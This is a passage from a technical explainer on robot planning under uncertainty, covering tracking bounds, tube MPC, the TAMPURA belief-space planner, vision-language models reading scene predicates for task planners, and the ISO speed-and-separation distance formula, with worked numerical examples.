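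After each round of training, a solver searches for a combination of error, planner command and disturbance that violates these conditions. Any violations go into the training data for the next round. The process ends when the solver finds no violations or after a maximum number of rounds. If the solver finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region searched, up to the solver's numerical precision.

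Li and colleagues applied this method to the ten-state drone with the same wind and speed limits as in 2017. In a simulated flight among obstacles, the drone stayed within its bound and hit nothing. In a separate test on a car model, training with the solver's counterexamples substantially reduced the share of randomly sampled states that violated the conditions. The method's main advantage over decomposition is that the model does not have to split into independent parts. Li and colleagues do not compare their bound with the earlier 0.81 m, and they have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

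### Comparison with tube model predictive control

Tube model predictive control (tube MPC) also surrounds a planned trajectory with a region, or tube, the robot will not leave. It repeatedly optimises a trajectory for an undisturbed model of the robot, keeps that trajectory a set distance from obstacles, and uses feedback to hold the real robot inside the tube. The one-dimensional example gives such a tube, extending 0.15 m on each side of the planned trajectory.

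If planning and tracking use the same model, the robot can follow the trajectory exactly when nothing disturbs it, so the tube only has to cover wind and similar disturbances. FaSTrack's bound also has to cover abrupt movements of the planner's point that no drone could copy, so it is often wider. But FaSTrack works with almost any planner and needs little computation in flight, while tube MPC has to repeatedly solve an optimisation problem with the more detailed model.

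Designers can combine features of both. *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives a simulated quadcopter a different tube for each speed, much like switching between planners. *Embedded Hierarchical MPC for Autonomous Navigation* (Benders, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses a slow optimisation for planning and a fast one for tracking, both with the same nonlinear model. This let a real quadrotor, using its onboard computer, plan five times as far ahead as it could with a single optimisation. The paper's proof that the drone avoids static obstacles assumes a model without disturbances.

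## A robot arm that plans with probabilities about objects and outcomes

Clearances and tracking bounds keep a robot's movements away from obstacles, but they don't determine whether it should pick up an object now or look more closely first. Suppose a robot arm has to clear a cup from a table. The cup is glass with probability 0.3 and metal otherwise. A firm grasp breaks glass half the time, with a penalty of 10 points for a break. A gentle grasp is safe for glass but too weak for metal. A close look carries a penalty of 0.5 points and reveals the material.

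Grasping firmly right away loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 points on average, and looking first loses only 0.5, so the robot should look. But a planner that assumes the most likely material treats the cup as metal, predicts no loss from a firm grasp, and never looks. Looking is worthwhile once the probability of glass exceeds 0.1, but this planner treats the cup as metal until that probability reaches 0.5.

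*Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner called TAMPURA that compares the two options by their probabilities. The researchers tested it on five kinds of simulated task and two tasks with a real arm.

### Planners that count on one outcome

Weighing every outcome of every action would mean solving a full POMDP, which is impractical for most manipulation tasks. So in an early paper on robot planning under uncertainty, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use a planner that represents uncertainty about the present with a belief but predicts the future with an approximate model in which each action has one outcome. The robot monitors execution and replans when an action has a different outcome.

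Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez demonstrated such a planner on a real PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space* (2013). The planner works backwards from the final goal, and its goals and subgoals are statements about the robot's belief. If the robot must know a cup's position well to grasp it, finding that position becomes a subgoal, so the robot looks only where the task requires it.

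Replacing several possible outcomes with one is called determinization. There are several ways to do it:

- The planner assumes the likeliest observation.
- The planner may choose any outcome, but an outcome with probability p costs −log p. The cheapest plan is then the sequence of outcomes with the highest joint probability.
- The planner assumes that a failed action changes nothing and that the robot can repeat it. An action that costs c and succeeds with probability p then has an expected cost of c/p.

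The second method also goes wrong with the cup. Grasping firmly right away has a 0.85 probability of leaving the cup intact. Looking, seeing metal and then grasping firmly has a probability of only 0.7, because the cup may turn out to be glass. A robot that looks first can succeed with either material, but the planner prefers the immediate grasp because each plan includes only one outcome per action, which leaves out the chance of succeeding after seeing glass.

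SS-Replan, the system in *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019), uses the third method and replans after every action. To save time, it first tries to keep the remaining actions, objects and grasps from the old plan and recompute only the poses and movements that depend on the new observation. The c/p rule works when the robot can try again after a missed grasp, but not when the grasp shatters the cup.

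### A margin inside the task plan

TAMPURA keeps a belief about such things as object poses and classes, but its task planner works with a much coarser description. Engineers define belief predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the belief. For an object's position, the predicate has the form

P(object within δ of x) > 1 − ε

Here δ is the largest position error the engineer allows, and ε is the accepted probability of a larger error. A related predicate is true if some position x meets this condition, meaning the robot has located the object well enough to act.

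This is a safety margin inside the task plan. Suppose δ is 1 cm, ε is 0.05, and errors occur along one axis. If each camera frame has a random error of 2 cm, the object has a 38% chance of being within 1 cm of a single measurement. Averaging 16 independent frames reduces the error to 0.5 cm and raises the chance to just over 95%, so the predicate becomes true and the robot may grasp the object.

However, the predicate describes the robot's belief, so it can be true when the object is elsewhere. If the belief does not account for a calibration error that shifts every frame, the predicate becomes true for the wrong place and the gripper misses.

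Evaluating all the predicates turns a belief into a list of true and false values, called an abstract belief. Many beliefs produce the same list, so the planner has far fewer cases to consider.

Engineers also describe each action. One example in the paper is picking up an object:

| Part of the description | Picking up an object |
| --- | --- |
| Preconditions | The robot has located the object well enough, and its hand is probably empty. |
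| Certain effect | The object's position on the table is no longer known. |
| Uncertain effects | The object may break. The robot may end up holding it. |
| What the odds depend on | Whether the robot believes the object is glass |

The two uncertain effects give four possible outcomes. The engineer lists what may happen but not how likely it is. If simulation shows that glass breaks more often, finding out what an object is made of becomes useful, and the planner can add an observation to its plan without a rule requiring it.

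### Finding the probabilities by simulation

Simulating every action from every abstract belief would take too long. TAMPURA uses optimistic plans to decide which simulations are worth running:

1. A deterministic planner searches for plans to the goal and may choose the outcome of each action. In the tests, it produced 20 plans at a time.
2. From the steps in these plans, the software picks those whose outcome probabilities are most uncertain and simulates them.
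3. It counts how often each predicted outcome occurs and makes the rare ones more expensive.
4. It plans again with the new costs, and repeats the process up to a fixed number of simulations.

After s simulations produce the predicted outcome and f do not, a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution describes what the robot has learned about the outcome's probability. With no simulations, the distribution is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The planner uses an optimistic estimate of the probability. In round i, this estimate is the value that the true probability has a 1 − 1/i chance of being below. The outcome's cost is the negative logarithm of the estimate.

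Suppose a grasp succeeds in 2 of 10 simulations. The mean of the Beta distribution is 25%, but the optimistic estimate in round 10 is about 42%, so the grasp may be worth simulating more. If it instead succeeds in 20 of 100, the optimistic estimate in the same round is about 26%, and the planner is more likely to try something else. A grasp that the arm cannot reach fails every time and gradually drops out of the plans.

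The optimism serves only to choose simulations. For the actual decision, the software builds a small decision process from the abstract beliefs and simulated actions. The probability of each outcome, T̂, is the fraction of simulations in which it occurred. The value V of an abstract belief b is then

V(b) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b′</sub> T̂(b′ | b, a) [r + γV(b′)]

where a is an action, b′ the resulting abstract belief, r the reward and γ = 0.98 the discount factor. An algorithm called LAO* solves this without examining every belief. It explores only those that the best policy so far can reach, revises their values, and stops when no unexplored ones remain under that policy. In the cup example, which counts costs instead of rewards, it compares 1.5 with 0.5 and chooses to look.

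The robot carries out the first action and updates its belief. It runs new simulations only if the resulting abstract belief is outside the model. The models stayed small in the five main tests, where the software visited between 5 and 118 abstract beliefs on average before the first action.

TAMPURA may overlook rare accidents when it has simulated an action only a few times, because it assigns a probability of zero to any outcome that never occurs in simulation. If a grasp breaks the cup 5% of the time, 10 simulations have a 60% chance of showing no breakage. The tests allowed at most 1,000 simulated actions in total before each real one.

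### Results in simulation

Curtis and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each task. The score is the discounted return, which is higher when the robot reaches the goal in fewer actions and zero if it never does. The two determinized planners used the same simulation method as TAMPURA to learn probabilities. The last column gives the scores of a planner that considers all outcomes but treats them as equally likely.

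| Task | TAMPURA | Likeliest observation | Outcomes weighted by −log p | All outcomes equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put objects of one class in a bowl | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Stack cubes with uncertain poses | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Find and pick up a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Push a puck with unknown friction to a target | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
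| Gather blocks while the robot's own position grows uncertain | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

TAMPURA has no advantage in stacking cubes, because most failures there are recoverable and an observation has only two possible results. If the gripper misses a cube, the robot can replan and try again, so assuming the grasp would succeed does little harm.

Replanning helps less when an action closes off later options. In the search task, the robot must not drop anything, so it can't recover from a drop by replanning. The hidden object can also be in many places, so a plan that assumes one of them is usually wrong. Probabilities matter in this task too, because a large object hides more space than a small one. The planner that treated all outcomes as equally likely did not favor searching behind the large one.

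The standard errors of most determinized scores are between 0.06 and 0.10, so the advantages in finding the hidden object and gathering blocks are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for the puck is less certain. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning during each puck run scored 0.47, close to TAMPURA's 0.52. The puck task takes only a few actions, and the same method scored zero on the other four tasks.

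In a separate grid-world test, TAMPURA's method did better than a determinized planner that had the true outcome probabilities. This is good evidence that determinization itself causes part of the loss.

In these tasks, good plans have the robot gather information by inspecting an object with its wrist camera, nudging the puck to learn its friction, or driving to a beacon to find its own position. The robot can also reduce uncertainty without sensing, by pulling a cube into the corner of a hook so that the cube ends up in a predictable place.

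Average planning time in these five tasks ranged from 21 to 129 seconds per action, including the time to simulate the chosen action. Finding the hidden object took an average of 5.4 actions at 57 seconds each, or about five minutes. Curtis and colleagues had not optimised the software for speed, but they acknowledge that planning time is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

### Two tasks on a real arm

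In the first real task, an arm with a camera on its gripper searched a cluttered table for a small cube. The belief included the probability that each visible object was hiding the cube, and the arm tended to move large objects first. In one run, it ruled out every place except under a green cup and a yellow cup, then looked under the green one. The yellow cup was too wide for the gripper.

The main failures came from things the belief did not represent. The stored camera poses were probably badly calibrated, and the camera's cord pulled on the arm. Planning also sometimes failed because the software had sampled too few grasps and viewpoints.

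In the second task, the arm put cubes into a bowl while a person's hand moved around the table. The software divided the space into small cells and set a cell's occupancy probability to 1 when the camera saw something there. The probability then decayed until the next sighting. For a planned movement through cells with probabilities P<sub>i</sub>, the estimated collision probability was

1 − ∏(1 − P<sub>i</sub>)

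The arm chose an order for the cubes that kept this risk low, and sometimes waited for the hand to leave. The risk estimate applies to cells the same product formula that Janson and colleagues criticised for waypoints, so dividing the same path into smaller cells raises the estimate. It is useful for ranking movements evaluated on the same grid, but it is not a reliable probability of hitting the person.

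Curtis and colleagues describe the arm's behaviour in both tasks, which shows that the method can run on a real robot, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

### What engineers have to supply

TAMPURA depends on people to write the predicates, the action descriptions and the software that updates the belief. If an engineer leaves "the object may break" out of an action's description, the planner does not account for breakage. The simulator can correct some omissions. For example, when a simulated movement hits an object, the simulator can report that the odds of each outcome also depend on that object's position.

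The simulator's errors are harder to correct. Suppose it predicts that 5% of firm grasps break glass, when 50% actually do. The planner calculates an average loss of 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.15 points, less than the 0.5 points it would lose by looking, so it grasps at once. The true average loss is still 1.5 points. More simulations would only make the 5% estimate more precise. The five simulated tasks provide little evidence about this problem, because the planner's simulations matched the world in which the robot acted.

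### Checking what a plan takes for granted

The real-arm tests also relied on known object shapes. With unfamiliar objects, a probability distribution over every possible shape quickly becomes too large to plan with. In *Visibility-Aware Task and Motion Planning with Task-Centric Perception*, Chintalapudi, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a single guess at each object's shape and make the robot check the parts of the guess that matter.

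An ordinary TAMP solver first makes a plan as if the guesses were right. The software then works out which points in space the plan depends on. The space the arm will sweep through must be visibly empty, and there must be a surface where the fingers will close. If the camera has not seen enough of these points, the software adds a step to look at them before the grasp. It also checks the destination before the grasp, because an object in the hand would block the wrist camera.

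The tests used a real arm, with ten trials per task:

| Task | With planned looks | Updates shapes but plans no looks | One initial view only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move two stacked cubes onto bread | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Move a teacup onto a plate | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Move supplies from behind boxes onto a tray | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Planned looks made a large difference only in the last task. In the other two, the robot had to remove an object to reach the next one, which also gave it a better view. In the last task, boxes hid the supplies but didn't block the arm, so the robot learned nothing unless it looked on purpose. With ten trials, even a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

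The method needs every object named in the goal to appear in the first image. It also assumes that the robot can get a clear camera view without moving anything out of the way.

### Looking again or moving something

On a crowded shelf, another look may show nothing new. *Imagine-TAMP* (Singha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares looking again right away with removing an object first. A planner that minimizes the number of actions chooses "look, pick up the can" over a longer plan that first moves a box, even if the box blocks every available view.

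Their software uses a generative model to fill in the hidden part of the scene and places an imaginary target at its most likely position. It then renders small images from possible camera positions and counts how many pixels of the target would be visible. It heavily penalizes views that show little of the target, so it can choose the longer plan if it gives a better view.

In 50 simulated shelf scenes, this raised the success rate from 46% to 84%. The new planner succeeded in every scene where the other one did, and in 19 more. On an open table, where the camera could move around the clutter, the rates were 96% and 100%.

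The gain in success came mainly from a cost rule that made the planner more likely to move objects. When Singha and colleagues removed the visibility cost but kept the cost of arm movements, success stayed at 84%, but the robot removed 2.46 objects per scene instead of 2.12. The imagined views therefore saved some effort but added little to the success rate. Tests on a real robot covered only four trials.

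After a failed search, the software lowers the probability of each place the camera should have seen. If a view shows 90% of a possible target and the detector finds visible targets 90% of the time, the weight of that place falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of its former value. A second failed look from the same spot would reduce it to under 4% of the original value, because the software treats the two looks as if they were independent.

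*Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that poor lighting or an obstruction would cause the same error each time the robot observes from the same region. Its planner therefore gives no weight to repeated observations from that region, and the robot has to move to learn more. In one simulated example, a drone has to check three forest sites for fires, where the initial probabilities of a fire are 0.35, 0.84 and 0.89, and leave by one of two exits to report what it found. The drone observed only two of the sites before choosing an exit, and its plan had a calculated success probability of 0.93. That probability depends on the assumed sensor accuracy being correct, and the method does not account for errors in the drone's motion.

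### Planning for the unlikely result

A determinized planner can fail when the goal depends on an unlikely outcome. In an example from *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026), a robot has to stack blocks by colour, but only one side of each block is coloured. Each look has a one-in-six chance of showing that side. Because the planner assumes the likeliest result, it plans as if every look will fail and may find no plan.

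Phiquepal and Toussaint plan a tree of movements that branches wherever an observation could change what the robot should do. The optimisation weights each branch's cost by its probability, so it improves likely branches most. But collision limits and other constraints apply in full to every branch, however unlikely. If the assumptions hold, the robot already has a movement for whatever it sees and does not need to replan.

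The tree method suits problems with few hypotheses, because their number grows quickly with the number of objects. Three blocks with six possible orientations each give 6³ = 216 combinations, before counting colours. The method also assumes that each movement has a predictable result. TAMPURA can handle a grasp that sometimes slips, but the tree method leaves such errors to the controller.

### Tests that change the scene

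A camera cannot show whether a pen has ink or a drawer is locked. In *I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026), the robot finds out by drawing a line or pulling the handle. Two predicates record whether the robot has tested each property and whether the result was positive. The planner assumes every test will succeed, and the robot revises the plan if one fails.

Such tests can also disrupt the rest of the plan. Pushing a mug to see whether it moves may leave it in the path of the next movement. The software keeps the later actions that still work and makes a short plan to get to the first one it can reach.

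In Yuan and Holladay's simulations, this method completed 152 of 160 trials, and a planner that starts from scratch after each mismatch completed 145 of 160. The method mainly saved time. In the hardest container task, it cut average replanning time during execution from 237 to 22 seconds, counting only trials in which both methods succeeded.

The method assumes that every test gives the right answer. On the real arm, if the robot pushes an object with more than 10 N and it does not move, the robot marks it as immovable and never tests it again. The robot would therefore wrongly rule out a mug that needs a push of 12 N or is briefly stuck to the table. If the robot instead kept a probability that the object can move, it could test again, but it would have to track how reliable each test is.

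### How much noise a fixed plan survives

Some systems cannot easily replan, so it helps to know in advance how often a fixed plan will work. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez et al., 2025) defines a plan's robustness as the probability that it reaches the goal when the starting conditions vary. The variation can come from recorded data or a model of the uncertainty. The goal can include a tolerance, such as stopping a car between 99 and 101 m down the road.

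To estimate the score, the software draws N starting states, simulates the unchanged plan from each, and counts the successes S. A Beta(S + 1, N − S + 1) distribution then gives a confidence interval. With 95 successes in 100 simulations, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 98%. If all 100 succeed, the robustness is at least 97% with 95% confidence.

Earlier measures dealt with other sources of error. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) assesses plans when action descriptions are incomplete, and notes that making a plan more robust often requires extra or higher-cost actions. *Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (2019) calculates how far quantities such as action durations can vary before a plan becomes invalid. In a robot example, using these ranges reduced replanning and raised the success rate.

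Percassi and colleagues' score applies only to tasks in which the varying quantities never make an action impossible. In one of their examples, a two-armed Baxter robot bends a jointed object into a desired shape, and it can turn each joint whatever the starting angle. The method does not cover a grasp that is possible only if the cup is where the plan places it.

The score also counts every failure equally. If a firm grasp breaks the glass cup 15% of the time and never fails in any other way, its robustness is 85%. A grasp that misses 15% of the time but leaves the cup unharmed has the same score, although the robot could try again after a miss.

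## Task planners that read the scene with pretrained vision models

Engineers who use TAMPURA have to write the software that turns camera images into beliefs about predicates. A pretrained vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text, can do part of this conversion. The software sends it a camera image with a question such as "Is the drawer open?", and a symbolic planner, which works with predicates, treats the answer as a fact. If the answer is wrong, the plan is based on an incorrect description of the scene.

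In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) have the planner prepare for several likely readings of the scene instead of one. In simulated tests, this raised the share of plans that reached the goal from 16.7% to 32.6% for block stacking and from 70.7% to 80.0% for sorting groceries.

### How errors accumulate

If a VLM reads each predicate in a scene correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it reads 20 predicates correctly is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%. In *ViPlan*, a benchmark for planning from images, a single attempt at a task can require up to 120 answers (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025). At 97% each, all 120 would be correct only 2.6% of the time.

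A plan can still work if the errors are in predicates it does not use. If fetching a cup depends on only five of the 20 predicates, the chance that all five are correct is 86%. In Azran and Keren's grocery tests, the most likely reading was correct in every detail for only 28% of the images, but plans based on it succeeded 71% of the time.

The calculation is wrong when errors share a cause. Suppose glare spoils 3% of the images and makes the VLM misread all 20 predicates in them, and the VLM makes no other errors. Each predicate is still correct 97% of the time, and so is the complete state, rather than the calculated 54%.

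### Accuracy by predicate

Merler and colleagues measured how accurately VLMs read individual predicates in simulated block-stacking and household tasks. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on the easiest tasks.

| Block-stacking predicate | Accuracy | Household predicate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left of, right of | 100% | Holding | 87% |
| Clear (nothing on top) | 100% | On top of | 81% |
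| On | 99% | Inside | 68% |
| In column | 97% | Reachable | 66% |
| | | Next to | 60% |
| | | Open | 52% |

Five open-weight vision-language models, each paired with a symbolic planner, solved 46% of the block-stacking tasks on average but only 5% of the household tasks. The household score was low even though the simulator supplied the true values of predicates outside the camera's view.

When the same VLMs chose the actions directly, they solved 9% of the block-stacking tasks and 34% of the household tasks. One VLM solved 24% of the household tasks whether it saw the real images or blank ones, so some of the success on these tasks came from general knowledge and the written task information. The best current models probably read scenes more accurately, although Merler and colleagues found little difference between GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.2.

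### From answers to a set of possible states

Azran and Keren use the VLM's probabilities instead of only its answers. Their software works in six steps:

1. For each predicate, it asks a yes-or-no question and reads the probabilities that the VLM gives to "yes" and "no". If these are 0.54 and 0.36, the predicate's probability is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.
2. It corrects the probabilities with a curve fitted to images with known answers, because a VLM can be systematically overconfident or underconfident.
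3. It leaves a predicate undecided if the image gives too little evidence, such as whether a shelf behind a closed fridge door is clear. An undecided predicate keeps its earlier probability, or gets 0.5 if it has none.
4. To find the probability of a complete state, it multiplies the probabilities of the individual predicates, as if their errors were independent.
5. It discards impossible states and rescales the rest. A planner called Fast Downward can often derive the necessary rules from the task description, such as that an item can be on only one table at a time.
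6. It collects states in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold θ.

Suppose the VLM gives a probability of 0.4 that the milk is on the counter, 0.7 that it is in the fridge and 0.9 that the gripper is empty. The milk must be in exactly one of the two places. These are the numbers from the paper's own worked example, and they leave four possible states:

| State | Product of probabilities | After rescaling |
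| --- | --- | --- |
| Milk in the fridge, gripper empty | 0.378 | 70% |
| Milk on the counter, gripper empty | 0.108 | 20% |
| Milk in the fridge, gripper full | 0.042 | 8% |
| Milk on the counter, gripper full | 0.012 | 2% |

With θ = 0.8, the planner has to prepare for the first two states, which together have a probability of 90%.

Thirty predicates have more than a billion combinations of true and false values, so the software does not list them all. It starts from the most likely state and changes one predicate at a time, always continuing from the most likely state it has not yet examined. In the tests, it typically examined fewer than 160 states even with θ = 0.99, although in the worst case the number of states examined grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

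Azran and Keren prove that this search returns the smallest set that reaches the threshold. The proof takes the calculated probabilities as given, so it does not guarantee that the true state is in the set. With θ = 0.9, the set contained the true state for 93% of the block-stacking images, 78% of the grocery images and 86% of the images from ALFWorld, a household simulator with hidden objects. Conformal prediction could in principle calibrate θ to the measured coverage, but Azran and Keren leave this to future work.

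They also simulated a disturbance, such as bad lighting, that made the VLM misread several predicates at once. The sets still contained the true state 84–98% of the time, but they were up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. In the worst case, the most likely state was correct only 3.8% of the time. The software received the exact average error rate of every predicate, including the effect of the disturbance, so the test measures the harm from ignoring shared causes but not the harm from wrong error rates.

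### Planning for every state in the set

Conformant planning looks for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, without relying on observations along the way. If a bowl may be inside a cabinet or on top of it, the robot can open the cabinet before reaching for the bowl, and the plan works either way.

Sometimes no such sequence exists. For example, a cup may be glass or metal, and no single grasp suits both. Contingent planning lets the plan branch on observations, so the robot can look first and then choose the grasp.

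A larger set covers more of the possible errors, but it may leave the planner with no plan that works for every state. Azran and Keren's full method therefore looks for the largest set of likely states for which the planner still finds a plan. The set's total probability serves as a confidence score. When they grouped the block-stacking tasks by difficulty, this score correlated with the success rate at 0.87.

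### Results and the cost of looking again

The main tests used GPT-4.1 and one image per task, with 1,200 block-stacking tasks and 600 grocery tasks.

| What the planner starts from | Block stacking | Groceries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely state | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Most likely state, with low-confidence predicates treated as unknown | 16.8% | 73.3% |
| Set of likely states | 32.6% | 80.0% |
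| True state (from a later run) | 100% | 95.0% |

The rules about impossible states were essential. With a weaker set of rules, the method succeeded in only 16.2% of the block-stacking tasks.

The block-stacking results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1's most likely state was fully correct for 79% of the images, and a planner that starts from the true state always succeeds. Plans from the most likely state should therefore have succeeded at least 79% of the time, but they succeeded only 16.7% of the time. Azran and Keren do not explain the difference, so the doubled success rate is weak evidence on its own.

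Tests with five other VLMs also support the method. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, success rose from 35.0% to 84.1% for block stacking and from 66.2% to 80.5% for groceries. The method beat planning from the most likely state with all six VLMs in block stacking and with four in groceries. With the two smallest Gemma models, every method stayed near 10% in groceries because the models' probabilities contained too little information.

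In a separate simulation of 115 household tasks, the robot was told one hidden fact after making its first plan. This raised its success rate from 72.2% to 80.0% when it planned for the most likely state, and from 93.0% to 96.5% when it planned for the set of likely states. The fact was always correct and took no effort to obtain. A real robot would have to spend time opening a cupboard or moving its camera, so these results do not show when another look is worth the effort. Planning was also slow, at about 150 seconds per plan.

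*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) gives the rule that another look is worthwhile if the uncertainty exceeds the penalty for looking divided by the information the look should yield. Its system looks again when its confidence in a predicate that matters to the plan is below a threshold, typically 70%. Each look removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty, so three looks would remove about 64%.

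### Updating probabilities over time

*Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes software that keeps a probability for every predicate and updates it with each new image. The probability stays unchanged if the VLM's most likely answer is "null", meaning that the image does not show enough to judge the predicate. Otherwise, the software multiplies the old odds by the odds from the new image.

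The calculation treats the images as independent. In one of the paper's examples, the VLM confuses a book with a radio behind the gripper and reports that the robot is holding the book. If ten images from the same position each gave this false reading a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, the calculation would raise that probability to 98%.

Azran and colleagues prove that the robot eventually finds a plan that works from the true state if every predicate is visible often enough and the VLM favours the correct answer by some minimum margin in every image that shows the predicate. The second condition implies that the VLM's best guess about a visible predicate is always right, which rules out persistent misreadings like the one with the radio. This is much stricter than their description of the condition, which is that the VLM need only be better than a random guess.

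The paper illustrates the method with two household tasks and gives no success rates. In one task, a planner without a belief sends the robot straight to a bowl that is shut in a cabinet, while the new method has the robot open the cabinet first. A related paper, *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran and Navat, 2026), reports that its method completed more tasks in simulated households than planning from a single reading of the scene did.

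### Committing to one reading

If the VLM is accurate enough, one reading of the scene may suffice. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) treats every predicate as certainly true or certainly false and leaves beliefs to future work. Its VLM first lists the objects in the scene, then fills in a structured form, choosing the objects in each predicate from that list. This prevents errors such as giving one block two names. The planner needs no written action descriptions because it gets the result of each action from a simulator.

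The table compares SYMBOLIZER with the best published ViPlan results on easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Tasks (easy, medium, hard) | SYMBOLIZER | VLM reads predicates, planner chooses actions | VLM chooses actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block stacking | 100%, 100%, 76% | 100%, 76%, 48% | 84%, 48%, 12% |
| Household | 92%, 88%, 40% | 28%, 4%, 8% | 92%, 52%, 36% |

The block-stacking results show that one reading of the scene can support long plans when the scene is easy to see. The household results are less informative about vision because Azirar and colleagues supplied the starting states as text instead of images.

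In a simulated kitchen with small objects, the same VLM had an F1 score of 0.84 for finding objects and 0.70 for predicates. Both missed and invented items lower an F1 score, and a perfect score is 1. Predicates are harder partly because an error in listing an object carries over into every predicate about it. The planner succeeded in 60% of the kitchen tasks.

### What checks and replanning recover

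A robot can also query the VLM while carrying out the plan. In ViPlan, the software checks an action's preconditions before the robot acts and its effects afterwards. If an answer differs from the planner's prediction, the software reads the whole scene again and makes a new plan. This can correct for a failed grasp or a knocked-over bowl, provided the VLM detects the change.

The checks do not help if the VLM repeats its mistake. In one failed task, it wrongly reported that another block was on top of the orange block, so the planner found no way to move the orange block and stopped. In another, it reported that an open window was closed, so the planner told the robot to open it. The VLM can repeat this kind of error indefinitely, because trying to open an open window does not change the image. Merler and colleagues tried adding the failed action and the VLM's earlier answers to the next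 prompt, but this hardly changed the success rate.

Checking every answer can also cause needless replanning, because a VLM may change its answer from one image to the next. Azran, Navat and Keren's robot therefore makes a new plan in only three situations:

- The next action's preconditions do not hold in every state the plan has to cover.
- The total probability of those states has fallen below the threshold.
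- The robot has finished the plan, but the goal is still not probable enough.

### Objects and facts missing from the vocabulary

These probabilities do not cover objects or predicates missing from the planner's vocabulary. In Azran and Keren's grocery tests, for example, an item can fall on the floor, but the task description allows it to be only on a table or in the gripper. The true state is then missing from the list of possible states, so no threshold can include it. More images do not help either, because the software never checks whether the item is on the floor.

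SYMBOLIZER partly avoids this problem by letting the VLM list the objects it sees, but engineers still have to define the predicates. In *Grounded in Imagination* (2026), the agent writes its own beliefs and the rules for updating them. If it sees a cat on the coffee table, it can raise its estimate of the risk to the dishes there, even though no engineer has defined a predicate for that risk. But the agent may still overlook a danger or write a wrong rule.

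An execution check can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. If the milk falls on the floor, the VLM may correctly answer that it is not on the table. The software then reads the scene again, but its vocabulary can describe the milk only as on another table or in the gripper, so the next plan also starts from a false state. To recover, the robot needs a fallback that does not depend on that vocabulary, such as stopping after repeated failures and asking a person.

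## The separation distance between factory robots and people

Many factory robots already have a fallback that does not depend on the planner's description of the scene. In speed and separation monitoring, a safety system measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and slows or stops the robot before the two can touch. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the required distance in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Most of that specification is now part of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

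### The formula

The protective separation distance adds up everything that could bring the person and the robot closer together before the robot has stopped. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as

S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 s to stop.

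| Term | What it covers | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S<sub>h</sub> | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S<sub>r</sub> | The robot's movement during the reaction time | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S<sub>s</sub> | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z<sub>d</sub> | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
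| Z<sub>r</sub> | Error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S<sub>p</sub> | Total | 1.21 m |

The person's own movement makes up more than half of the total, and the two position errors make up only a tenth, so time matters more than accuracy. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 26 cm, because both the person and the robot keep moving. Halving the error in the person's position would shorten the distance by 5 cm, but 20 ms of extra processing would cancel that reduction. Averaging four images from a camera that takes 30 a second would halve its random error, but waiting for the three additional images takes 0.1 s. A one-second delay like the one Uber built into its braking would add 2.6 m.

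A slower robot needs less separation from people. Halving its speed to 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force, halves its stopping time, quarters its stopping distance, and reduces the required separation from 1.21 m to 0.81 m. The robot can therefore keep working at reduced speed as someone approaches.

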